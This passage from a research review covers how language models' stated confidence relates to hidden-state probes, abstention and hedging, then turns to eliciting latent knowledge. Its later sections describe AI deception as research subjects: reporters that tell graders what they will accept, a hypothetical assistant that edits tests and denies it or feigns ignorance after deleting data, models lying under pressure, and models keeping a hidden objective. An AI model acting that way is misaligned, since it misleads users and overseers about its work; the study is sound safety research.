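Changing only the numbers can produce contradictions, such as "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35. Another language model therefore rated each edited response for coherence, and only those with the top rating could enter the training set. After fine-tuning, the model states its confidence without a probe, but preparing the data requires access to hidden states, which outside users of a commercial model usually don't have.

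A variant called Probe-SD-Q labels every response with the average probe score of all 20 responses to the same question. Xi and colleagues also tried the same procedure with two other labels. One was measured accuracy, the share of the 20 responses that were right, and the other was the share that agreed with the response being labelled. The next table gives the results for Qwen3-14B. Its last two columns show averages over the three datasets left out of training.

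| Source of the confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Fine-tuned, confidence left unchanged | 0.159 | 0.814 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Fine-tuned on measured accuracy | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned on agreement | 0.063 | 0.876 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.913 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
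| Probe-SD | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Probe-SD-Q | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.785 |
| The probe itself | 0.014 | 0.948 | 0.062 | 0.795 |

Fine-tuning without changing the confidence values had almost no effect, so the improvement came from the new values. Ministral-3-8B improved by a similar amount. Its ECE on the other datasets fell from 0.634 to 0.140 with Probe-SD and to 0.089 with Probe-SD-Q.

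Probe-SD lowered the model's stated confidence selectively. On the tenth of TriviaQA questions where the original Qwen3-14B was least confident, it stated 68% confidence on average and was right 14% of the time. Probe-SD reduced the stated confidence to 30%, which is still too high. On the tenth where the original was most confident, both models stated about 99% and were almost always right.

ConfTuner, an earlier method, needs no probe. It trains the model's final stated confidence directly on whether each answer was graded correct, using a Brier penalty. In a single run, it separated right from wrong answers on new datasets better than Probe-SD did. But about a fifth of its responses also mentioned a confidence during the reasoning, and in 28% of those, the final confidence differed from it by more than 20 points. With Probe-SD, such mismatches occurred in 0.1% of cases.

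### Why a less accurate label taught better

On new datasets, the model trained on measured accuracy had twice the ECE of the model trained on probe scores, even though measured accuracy was the better estimate. With ten responses per question, its typical error was 0.08, compared with 0.19 for the average probe score. Measured accuracy is also the more obvious label, since it directly shows how often the model gets a question right.

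To find out why, Xi and colleagues separated the ranking of the training examples by confidence from the confidence numbers themselves. They trained one model with the ranking from measured accuracy and the range of numbers from the probe. Its ECE on new datasets was 0.233, no better than the 0.228 from measured accuracy alone. A second model, with the ranking from the probe and the range from measured accuracy, had an ECE of 0.145, compared with 0.113 for Probe-SD. Most of Probe-SD's advantage therefore came from the probe's ranking.

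Almost all of the benefit came from questions that the models hardly ever answered correctly. On these, the model trained on measured accuracy stated 29% confidence on average, while the model trained with only the probe's ranking stated 18%. The same problem appeared in training, where 104 of 1,000 questions had a measured accuracy below 5%. On those questions, the confidence of the model trained on measured accuracy differed from its training labels by an average of 27 points, compared with 14 points for the models trained with the probe's ranking.

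Xi and colleagues suggest that the model can learn a label only if its hidden state contains the information needed to predict it. Suppose the hidden state looks the same for a fact the model has right and a falsehood it has learned equally firmly. Labels based on measured accuracy would be 100% for the first and 0% for the second, and the model could fit both only by memorizing the individual questions, which doesn't help with new ones. The probe gives both the same label, which is less accurate but follows a rule the model can apply to other questions. This extends Schulman's point, that training targets work best when they depend on something the model can detect, from answers to confidence.

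The evidence is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. A probe's score is a simple function of a hidden state, and labels from a simple function may be easier to learn whether or not they describe the model's own knowledge. One way to test this would be to train the model on labels from a probe of a different model's hidden states, much as Kim and Moon trained models on another model's record. If this worked just as well, the advantage would not depend on the model already having the signal.

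The result did extend to multiple-choice questions, where a lucky guess can raise measured accuracy. Xi and colleagues fitted a new probe to questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Probe-SD reduced Qwen3-14B's ECE from 0.085 to 0.023, while training on measured accuracy increased it to 0.109. On a harder test with ten options per question, Probe-SD reduced ECE from 0.127 to 0.058, while training on measured accuracy increased it slightly to 0.130. Rearranging the options changed the stated confidence about half as much after Probe-SD as after training on measured accuracy.

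### What the copied number measures

Like stated confidence, the probe predicts which questions a model can answer much better than it predicts which of the model's answers to a single question are right. Among answers to the same question, its AUROC was only 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B. Counting how many of the model's samples agreed with an answer worked about as well (0.637 and 0.669).

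The probe is therefore of little use for choosing an answer. When Qwen3-14B answered each TriviaQA question 32 times, the answer with the highest probe score was right on 77.8% of questions, and the most common answer was right on 77.1%. At least one of the 32 answers was right on 87.9% of questions.

This explains why Probe-SD-Q could replace the score for each response with an average for the question without doing worse. The number the model learns to state is closer to Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), the chance of getting a question right, than to P(True), the chance that a particular answer is right. But a user who reads "York, 66" will probably take the number as the model's confidence that York is the right answer.

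Performance also drops on very hard questions. On SimpleQA, the trained Qwen3-14B had an ECE of 0.113, about a sixth of the original model's, but its AUROC was only 0.671. It answered 7.6% of the questions correctly and still overestimated its accuracy. Its Brier score was 0.105, worse than the roughly 0.07 it would have scored by stating 7.6% confidence every time.

Without refitting, the TriviaQA probe ranked Qwen3-14B's answers to competition mathematics problems well, with an AUROC of 0.864 against 0.638 for stated confidence. But its probabilities were far too low (ECE 0.398), because it had been fitted on questions where the model was right 73% of the time, and the model was right on 94% of these problems. The trained model's own confidence also ranked mathematics answers well, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.718 after the same fine-tuning with the confidence left unchanged, so part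 of what it learned transferred to a subject absent from the fine-tuning. The probe would still need recalibration to give usable probabilities on mathematics.

The trained model also still rated some consistent errors as more likely right than wrong, on average. On some MMLU questions, Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong option however the researchers ordered the options. Its confidence in these answers averaged 89% before it was trained to copy the probe and 69% afterward, close to the probe's average score of 67%.

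### Numbers and markers inside the network

Training by reward can also connect a model's stated confidence to information already inside the model, and there is some evidence of how this happens. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the same reward as RLCR to train Llama-3-8B to state its confidence after its answer.

Unlike Xi and colleagues' run on Qwen3-14B, this training changed the model's stated confidence a great deal. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers given with confidence above 70% fell from 89% to 4%. Results varied between datasets, however. On TriviaQA, ECE fell only from 0.242 to 0.211, because the model became underconfident. It answered 68% of the questions correctly but stated an average confidence of about 48%.

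Guo and colleagues then examined how training had changed the model at the point where it writes its confidence. They converted the hidden state at each layer into the number the model would write if it stopped at that layer. In the original model, this number was high by the last layer for both right and wrong answers. After training, the late layers produced low numbers for many of the wrong answers.

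Guo and colleagues also compared how each model's hidden states were arranged relative to one another, using a similarity score on which 1 means the two models have the same arrangement. The score stayed close to 1 in every layer. They infer that the original model already had a weak internal signal of confidence, and that training mostly changed how the late layers turned it into a number.

A second version of Llama-3-8B learned to write an explicit uncertainty marker, a fixed word in brackets, whenever a step in its reasoning seemed unreliable. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and earned 0 with it. Using the marker therefore pays when

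3.5*p* > 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the chance of being right. This holds when *p* is below about 57%.

The marker appeared in about 82% of responses with wrong answers, up from 46% when the original model was only instructed to use it. It also appeared in about 36% of responses with right answers, up from 3%. The marker is useful for deciding when to look something up, but a user who distrusted every marked answer would discard many correct ones.

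Training for the marker had a wider effect inside the network than training for the number. Training for the number changed the model's next-token probabilities mainly at the digits of the stated confidence, while training for the marker also changed them in the surrounding words. Training for the marker also moved the hidden states progressively further from the original model's in the late layers. Both kinds of training changed the parameters by similar amounts and in similar places, so the difference does not come from one kind of training being stronger.

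Guo and colleagues conclude that training the model to state a number sharpens an existing signal, while training it to insert a marker requires it to build a new internal state. The format may explain part of this difference, because the model writes its confidence once, in a fixed place, but may need to insert a marker at any point in its reasoning and then continue. Hidden states that keep their arrangement show only that training didn't need to reorganize them, so the number could still come from a general estimate of how hard the question is.

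In another test, altering the hidden state at the point where the model writes its confidence had almost no effect, while altering randomly chosen points in the reasoning had a larger effect. This suggests that the model builds its stated confidence from its earlier reasoning, although changing one position at a time can't show the whole process.

### The answer key behind the probe

The main objection to Probe-SD is that its probe may not measure internal knowledge. Xi and colleagues fitted the probe to graded answers, so it detects whatever in the hidden state predicts a grade, which could be the obscurity of a name or the difficulty of a topic. If so, the method indirectly trains the model's stated confidence on the grades.

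There is good evidence that probes pick up such cues. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) warns that the length of the reasoning, the form of the answer and the difficulty of the problem all predict correctness, so a probe can score well from these alone. Ashuach and colleagues reduced questions to their names and nouns and found that familiarity with these accounted for a substantial part of the probes' performance on factual questions.

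Wikipedia page views can detect some errors almost as well as a probe. Cheang and colleagues used the page views of a question's subject to detect errors that did not come from a strong association, and got an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.93 for their best probe. The model they trained to refuse such errors also refused 28% of the questions that a strong association had led it to get wrong and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so its refusals did not distinguish between these two groups.

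The best reply is that the answer key only helps the probe find information that was already in the hidden states, because fitting a probe doesn't change the model. The Qwen3-14B probe has about 5,000 parameters and was fitted without the test questions or their answers.

Xi and colleagues also fitted a predictor to the same grades using only visible features, namely the length of the reasoning, the stated confidence, the number of hesitations and the token probabilities. On the datasets left out of training, this predictor had an AUROC of 0.697 and an ECE of 0.332, compared with 0.795 and 0.062 for the probe. Both were fitted to the same grades, so the difference must come from the hidden states.

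The comparison of labels supports this reply. Measured accuracy follows the answer key more closely than the other label does, but training on it worked less well. If the model had mainly been learning the contents of the key, training on measured accuracy should have worked better.

Labels based on agreement among the model's own answers require no grading, and they also worked fairly well. On new datasets, they achieved 71% of Probe-SD's reduction in ECE for Qwen3-14B and 94% for Ministral-3-8B, but a smaller share of its gain in AUROC. Xi and colleagues still used the answer key in a small way, to balance the training examples to match the model's overall accuracy. For Qwen3-14B, choosing the examples at random made almost no difference to Probe-SD.

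The reply shows that the information is inside the model, but another model might hold the same information. *Generalized Correctness Models* suggests that much of it is shared, and Ashuach and colleagues' results limit how much could be unique to one model. Using each model's most informative layer, they found that a model's own hidden states predicted its correctness better than other models' hidden states did, by 0.012 to 0.081 in AUROC, on TriviaQA questions where the models disagreed. On school mathematics, other models' hidden states were better predictors for three of the four models. Probe-SD therefore probably teaches a model to state mostly a general judgement of difficulty, with a small contribution from its own memory on factual questions.

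## Whether stated confidence measures correctness or readiness to commit

RLCR and Probe-SD both treat a model's stated confidence as a poor estimate of its chance of being right. Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready the model is to commit to its answer. If so, users misread "90%" when they take it as the chance that the answer is right, and training that makes a model more cautious could lower the number without making it more informative.

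### Answering, rating and deciding

Kumaran of Google DeepMind adapted the design from animal experiments. In these experiments, a rat smells a mixture of two odours and goes left or right depending on which is stronger. It then either waits for a delayed reward or leaves to start again, and its willingness to wait indicates its confidence.

In the version for language models, a model first answers a multiple-choice question. It then receives a separate prompt containing the question and its answer, and rates how likely the answer is to be correct. It either picks one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", or gives a number from 0 to 100. Neither prompt mentions abstaining.

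In the second phase, the model sees the question and its answer again and chooses whether to show the answer to a user or abstain. The prompt urges caution and warns that some questions have no correct option, although every question has one.

Kumaran compared the two ratings with the probability the model gave its chosen option when answering, rescaled on separate questions to calibrate it. Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered a four-option version of SimpleQA and ten-option science questions from the MMLU-Pro test, without writing out any reasoning.

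### The decision-truth gap

Each signal has the usual AUROC for correctness and another for abstention, which is the chance that an answer the model commits to has higher confidence than one it withholds. The gap is the difference between them:

decision-truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

On SimpleQA, Gemma 4's class ratings predicted abstention (AUROC 0.796) better than correctness (AUROC 0.533, barely above chance), a gap of 0.26. The next table shows this gap for every model and signal.

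| Model and questions | Class rating | Number from 0 to 100 | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, SimpleQA | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 4, SimpleQA | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| Qwen 3, SimpleQA | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 3, MMLU-Pro | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4, MMLU-Pro | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
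| Qwen 3, MMLU-Pro | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

The gap for class ratings was positive in all eight rows and larger than the gap for token probability in each, though by only 0.02 for GPT-4o on SimpleQA. The gap for token probability was near zero in six rows. When Kumaran removed the warning from the prompt, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the pattern of gaps stayed the same.

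Every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, but only by 3 to 22 percentage points. On SimpleQA, for example, Gemma 3 withheld 75% of its wrong answers and 62% of its right ones. A rating that closely follows these decisions about which answers to withhold can't separate right answers from wrong ones well.

The two kinds of rating also agreed less than one would expect if both came from a single internal state. Their rank correlation was between 0.36 and 0.51 on SimpleQA and as low as 0.03 on MMLU-Pro. In the small Qwen2.5 models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, stated confidence had little relation to whether the model answered or passed, so the link Kumaran found may not hold for every model or prompt.

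### How an accurate rating could produce the same gap

A positive gap doesn't by itself show that a rating measures readiness to commit. The gap could also appear if the rating is a noisy estimate of whether the answer is correct and the model abstains whenever the rating falls below some threshold.

Suppose a model's confidence ratings are perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 0% and 100%. A right answer then has a higher rating than a wrong one in five sixths of pairs, so the ratings predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.83. If the model withholds every answer rated below 50%, the ratings predict abstention with an AUROC of 1. The gap of 0.17 is larger than the median of 0.13 for the class ratings in the table, even though the hypothetical ratings measure only the chance of being right. The gap arises because answers rated 60%, for example, are sometimes wrong, but the model always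 gives them.

Kumaran recognizes this problem and uses a further analysis to choose between the two accounts:

1. Take token probability as a stand-in for the model's evidence about the truth. It predicted correctness better than either rating in all eight combinations of model and test.
2. Fit a straight line that predicts the rating from token probability, and subtract the prediction from the rating.
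3. Test whether the remainder predicts correctness and abstention.

Kumaran reasons that if the rating is only a noisy measure of correctness, the part that token probability can't predict is noise and should predict neither abstention nor correctness. If the rating also reflects a separate readiness to commit, that remainder should predict abstention but not correctness. Kumaran also ran the reverse analysis, subtracting from token probability what the rating could predict. The table shows median AUROCs.

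| Remainder | Correctness | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Class rating, without what token probability predicts | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token probability, without what the class rating predicts | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The remainder of the class rating predicted abstention in all eight combinations, though much more strongly in some than in others. On SimpleQA, it kept 91% of the rating's above-chance power to predict abstention in Gemma 4 but only 17% in GPT-4o. Removing the answer's correctness and a measure of the question's difficulty as well made little difference.

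### What the analysis excludes

The result matches the prediction, but it would also follow from the rival account. On that account, the model compares its rating, including the noise, with a threshold, and abstains when noise pushes the rating below it. The remainder would therefore predict abstention but not correctness, as Kumaran found.

Kumaran's reasoning does rule out an explanation based on noise that affects only the rating, such as a chance choice between two neighbouring classes. The rating and the decision came from separate prompts, so such noise could not have influenced both. The analysis therefore shows that the rating and the decision share a factor that depends on the question and the answer. Token probability doesn't capture this factor, which hardly predicts whether the answer is right.

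That shared component could be a readiness to commit or a mistaken estimate of correctness. Familiar names can override Claude 3.5 Haiku's default refusal even when it lacks the requested fact. If familiarity also raised a model's estimate of its chance of being right, the model would overrate its wrong answers about familiar people and then commit to them. The remainder would again predict abstention but not correctness. A researcher could distinguish the two possibilities by telling the model, before it gives its rating, that an error would have serious consequences. The rating should fall if it reflects readiness to commit and stay the same if it reflects an estimate of correctness.

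Kumaran adds that in several combinations the remainder had an AUROC below 0.5 for correctness, so right answers tended to have lower remainders than wrong ones. The subtraction can cause such a reversal, but extra evidence about the truth could not. For example, Gemma 4 rated its confidence at 100 for nearly every answer on MMLU-Pro. Subtracting a multiple of token probability from a constant ranks the answers in the reverse order of token probability, and the remainder's AUROCs of 0.22 for correctness and 0.18 for abstention are close to one minus token probability's 0.79 and 0.82. Kumaran sets this case aside because the ratings barely vary, but ratings that bunch at a few values could cause milder reversals elsewhere.

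### Models that reason before answering

Kumaran repeated the experiment with four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and the reasoning version of Qwen 3 235B. Their accuracy ranged from 7% to 94% across four tests, which included open questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Kumaran collected only class ratings. The gap was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test, with a median of 0.16. The exception was Kimi K2 on Humanity's Last Exam, where it gave nearly every answer a very high rating.

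Ratings could predict abstention much better than correctness and still be a useful guide to correctness. On MMLU-Pro, for example, GPT-oss-120B's ratings had an AUROC of 0.96 for abstention and 0.77 for correctness.

The analysis of remainders is weaker for these models. By the end of its reasoning, a model has often settled on an answer and gives it a probability close to 1 whether it is right or wrong. This makes token probability a poor stand-in for the model's evidence about the truth, as Kumaran acknowledges. Token probabilities were available for seven of the 16 combinations, and the rating predicted correctness better than they did in four of the seven. The prompts for the rating and the decision also both included the model's written reasoning, so confident-sounding reasoning could by itself raise the rating and make the model commit.

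### The coming decision in Gemma's hidden states

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that Gemma 3 27B forms much of its confidence right after the answer, before the prompt asks for a rating. They replaced the hidden state at the first position after a high-confidence answer with the one from the same position after a low-confidence answer. The stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer had not changed.

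Kumaran trained two probes on the hidden state at this position, using 2,000 SimpleQA questions. One predicted whether the answer was right, and the other predicted whether the model would later withhold it.

| Probe | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for correctness | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| AUROC for the later decision | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Before Gemma 4 received the request to commit or abstain, its hidden state already predicted its decision better than the two ratings and token probability combined, by about 0.12.

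The four-option format may account for much of the difference between the probes, because no probe can predict a lucky guess. About 80% of Gemma 4's wrong answers were the option most similar to the right one. If the model always narrowed the choice to two options and guessed between them when it didn't know, its accuracy of 58% would mean that it knew only 16% of the answers. Even a probe that perfectly separated known answers from guesses would then have an AUROC of only about 0.63. On TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer and lucky guesses are rarer, the probe that Xi and colleagues trained on Qwen3-14B reached 0.948.

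Token probability reached 0.66 on the same questions, while the class ratings reached only 0.53, so the model has information about correctness that the ratings don't reflect. Guessing therefore doesn't fully explain the ratings' low score.

Kumaran also suggests that the signal about the decision arises mostly after the model has committed to an answer. At the last word of the question, the same kind of probe scored only 0.68 for Gemma 4's decision. But the answer options come after that word, so the signal could instead arise while the model reads them.

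The two probes used nearly unrelated directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, was −0.01 in Gemma 4. The model withheld 17% of its wrong answers and 14% of its right ones, so its decisions had almost nothing to do with correctness. That behaviour alone would lead us to expect a cosine near zero, so the result is weak evidence that the model represents truth and commitment separately. Gemma 3's cosine was also close to zero (−0.025), although its decisions were somewhat more selective.

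### Steering the decision

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Kumaran also altered the hidden states. In Gemma 4, Kumaran computed a rating direction as the difference between the average hidden states for answers with high and low class ratings, and computed a token-probability direction in the same way. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers. Kumaran then removed the part of the rating direction that lay along the token-probability direction and added the remainder to the hidden state as the model made its decision.

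Pushing Gemma 4 towards low confidence made it abstain more. Pushing it towards high confidence reduced abstention only slightly, perhaps because it already abstained on just 15% of the questions. The part of the token-probability direction that was separate from ratings also changed the decision, so both kinds of signal influence whether Gemma 4 commits to an answer. Kumaran did not try this separation on Gemma 3 because the two directions were too similar in that model (cosine of about 0.80).

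The effect was much larger in the earlier experiment on Gemma 3 27B, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, in which Kumaran and colleagues steered along a single direction based on token probabilities. Averaged over eleven layers, the model abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. They estimate that about two thirds of the effect came from moving probability between the abstention option and the real answers, and about a quarter from a change in how the model turned a given confidence into a decision.

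Steering changed accuracy much less than it changed how often the model answered. The model got 59.2% of its answers right when it answered a third of the questions, and 53.7% when it answered 93%. If steering did not change which answers the model preferred, the model was right on about 51% of the extra questions. The direction therefore strongly affected how often the model abstained, but it was poor at identifying the questions the model would get wrong.

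The earlier study also found that class ratings helped predict abstention in all four of its models after accounting for token probability. Kumaran and colleagues took this as a hint that models can detect their own errors using information that token probabilities don't contain. The later analysis of remainders is evidence against this interpretation, because what the ratings add to token probability mostly fails to predict errors.

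### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) also found that accuracy and stated confidence lie along nearly unrelated directions. They studied three small, older models (7 to 8 billion parameters) from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. One prompt asked the model only to answer a question, another only to rate its confidence that it could answer, and a third to do both.

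One probe used hidden states under the first prompt to predict how often the model would get each question right in 50 attempts. Another used hidden states under the second prompt to predict the confidence the model would state. Both worked well in Qwen2.5-7B, but the cosine between their directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so a low cosine does not rule out a weaker relation spread over several directions. Miao and Ungar therefore removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy. A new probe on what was left still explained 96% to 99% as much of the variation in stated confidence as before. Most of what determines the stated number seems separate from what predicts accuracy, at least in that model.

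They also subtracted the average hidden state for questions with low stated confidence from the average for questions with high stated confidence, and did the same for low and high accuracy. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine similarity between the two differences reached up to +0.26. When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, it fell as low as −0.63, so the direction of higher confidence partly opposed the direction of higher accuracy.

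Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging it. But their prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and they read the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The reversal must therefore come from the instructions, or from processing the model does as it reads them, rather than from written reasoning.

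They then used the accuracy probe to correct the stated confidence. The probe supplied a target rating for each question, and they steered the model along the confidence direction with the strength that had produced that average rating on separate questions. The model solved the problem in a separate run, because steering it while it both solved the problem and rated its confidence lowered its accuracy. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen.

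The correction shows that a model's stated confidence can carry information from its hidden states, a result Probe-SD achieves through training. It doesn't show that the model uses this information without intervention, because the probe learned from graded answers and the researchers set the correction's strength. They also note that the two directions may relate differently in larger models.

### Hedging words

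Most users never ask a model for a confidence score and instead judge its certainty from words such as "probably" or "I think". Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether each model uses such phrases consistently, even if not as a person would. They sampled several answers to each question and rated the model's intrinsic confidence in a statement higher when fewer of those answers contradicted it. They then averaged this confidence over all the statements in which a model used a particular phrase.

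Across 13 models and 11 datasets, phrases such as "probably" indicated fairly stable levels of confidence within one kind of task. A phrase's average confidence on training questions differed from the model's confidence on test questions by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When the test questions came from a different kind of task, the difference was 0.12 to 0.29. For GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so the same phrase can indicate quite different levels of confidence on different tasks.

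In most models, phrases ranked by answer consistency kept a similar order across tasks, but much of this similarity came from the difference between hedged and unhedged statements. When Liu and Cohan excluded unhedged statements, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 in Qwen3-32B. Whether these two models hedge is therefore some guide to how consistent their answers are, but their choice of hedge is a much weaker one.

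Hedging words may still be better calibrated than numbers. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages what range of probabilities various hedges conveyed to them. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among samples, then hedging words, then numbers. Training a pretrained model to follow instructions improved the calibration of its stated confidence, in both words and numbers, but worsened that of its internal signals (token probabilities and sample agreement).

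### Consequences for models trained to abstain

Most of the models in these experiments are not publicly known to have been trained to report calibrated confidence. The results therefore show what stated confidence measures by default, not what it could measure after training. Probe-SD made Qwen3-14B's stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so training can tie stated confidence more closely to correctness, at least on questions like those used in training.

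Training for abstention could simply make a model decline more questions, without making it better at recognizing its errors. The steering results show that a model can go from declining few questions to declining most of them with little change in the reliability of the answers it still gives. Rewarding "I don't know" might produce the same change. If the model's confidence ratings and its decisions to answer share an internal state, its stated confidence could fall as well, so the model would look more modest and its words would match its behaviour.

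Gemma 4's results on SimpleQA show why comparing two signals from the same model is a weak way to check confidence. Its class ratings agreed well with its decisions, but neither was strongly related to correctness.

Measuring the decision-truth gap before and after RLCR or Probe-SD would help show what such training changes, if researchers report both AUROCs. The gap would shrink if the ratings became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but also if the model's decisions merely became more erratic.

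## Self-reports that no answer key can check

Researchers can calculate an AUROC for correctness only if they know which answers are right. For many questions users might ask a model about itself, nobody has that information. For example, a user may want to know whether a coding assistant ran the tests it lists, or whether it noticed a problem it left out of its summary. Training on graded questions helps with such questions only if the honesty it rewards carries over to them.

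In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explained why it might not. The paper came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make powerful AI systems safe, and its title has become the usual name for the problem.

### Two ways to earn the same reward

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of the SmartVault, a building in which an AI system operates the devices that protect a diamond. The system's predictor takes the camera's current view and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system carries out the plan whose predicted video looks best to people. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and a video of a safe diamond could come from a plan that swaps in a fake or tampers with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it could not predict the video accurately.

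Christiano and colleagues consider adding a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Kadavath and colleagues later gave P(IK) a similar design. People can train the reporter only on situations they understand well enough to label, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. The direct translator puts the predictor's conclusions into words. The human simulator answers with what it predicts a person watching the video would believe. The two disagree only when the person would be wrong. If the labelers make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces those mistakes.

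A model that learns to state its confidence could likewise report either the chance that its answer is true or the chance that the grader will accept it. Suppose the model is trained with RLCR's reward, which is correctness minus the Brier score. It is 90% sure who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and it is right. The table compares the two kinds of report when the answer key is correct and when it contains an error that the model has learned to expect. The last row covers a question about the model's own work, in a case where the model edited the tests but the grader sees only its summary.

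| Question | Model that reports what it knows | Model that predicts the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Award winner, key correct | "90%", earns 0.99 | "90%", earns 0.99 |
| Award winner, key wrong | "90%", earns −0.81 | "10%", earns −0.01 |
| "Did you edit the tests to make them pass?" | "Yes" | "No" |

If the answer key is accurate, the two models get the same reward no matter how many factual questions the training includes. A grader that scored the last question by how plausible the answer looked could reward the false answer.

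### Which rule is easier to learn

When two rules earn the same reward, training will tend to produce whichever is easier to learn. Christiano and colleagues give reasons to expect honest reporting to be the easier one. A human simulator has to model how people reason about the whole scene, while a direct translator only has to find where the predictor's computation represents the things people ask about, and it can reuse work the predictor has already done.

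Research on language models gives this argument some support. Before any calibration training, a model's hidden states already contain a signal of whether its answer is correct, although researchers have mostly used an answer key to find it. Li and Gu needed only one training problem to connect their model's refusals to something it could already detect. If a model can earn the reward on graded questions through a simple link between an existing signal and its words, the same link might work on ungraded questions.

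However, the translator's advantage could disappear as models grow. A human simulator only needs to be as complex as human reasoning, no matter how large the predictor is, but a translator becomes more complex as the predictor's concepts move away from human ones. For example, if the predictor represents a room as atoms, the translator has to work out from the atoms how many people are in it. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit to how complex the translator could become.

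They also considered checking a reporter's answers for consistency. Comparing its answers about two nearly identical scenes might expose a reporter that mentions tampering only where a person could see signs of it. They objected that a bad reporter could learn to keep its answers consistent, but admitted that this objection is "very far from watertight". A later proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a bad reporter could get around this by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video.

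Pretraining on human text teaches a language model a great deal about what people believe and will accept, so the model may need little extra training to learn the dishonest rule, the human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work however training shaped the model, so they rejected any that could conceivably fail. In practice, training on questions that people can answer might be enough. The evidence so far is discouraging but limited. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for tasks beyond human supervision, including some that train on easy questions and are then applied to hard ones. No method did reliably well on the paper's three realistic challenges.

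### Knowing something and disclosing it

A calibrated model can still withhold what it knows. Suppose a coding assistant's stated confidence on trivia matches its accuracy perfectly. It could be 99% sure that it deleted a customer's database and still say "I don't know what happened to the data." A calibration test on trivia would never reveal that this uncertainty is false. Even on a graded quiz, a deliberate "I don't know" would look the same as ordinary over-refusal.

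Existing models sometimes fail to report what they know. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures whether models contradict their own beliefs, separately from whether those beliefs are accurate. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and most leading models did well on tests of truthfulness yet often lied under pressure. Xi and colleagues improved calibration in models from the Qwen3 family. Qwen3 models often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally give correct ones, so they evidently have some of the knowledge they fail to report.

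A model can also hide things without stating anything false, by leaving them out. Training that only penalizes false statements would miss this.

### From factual errors to hidden objectives

The best evidence that honesty learned in one setting can carry over to others comes from *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The assistant answered correctly in half of them and incorrectly in the rest. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the assistant always replied honestly.

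The researchers tested the model on four long tasks, with 20 to 150 turns of conversation or tool use. The instructions gave it an objective and told it to keep that objective secret. In one task, the model booked travel for a conference but was secretly supposed to use only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had a hidden objective and compared its replies with those from runs without one.

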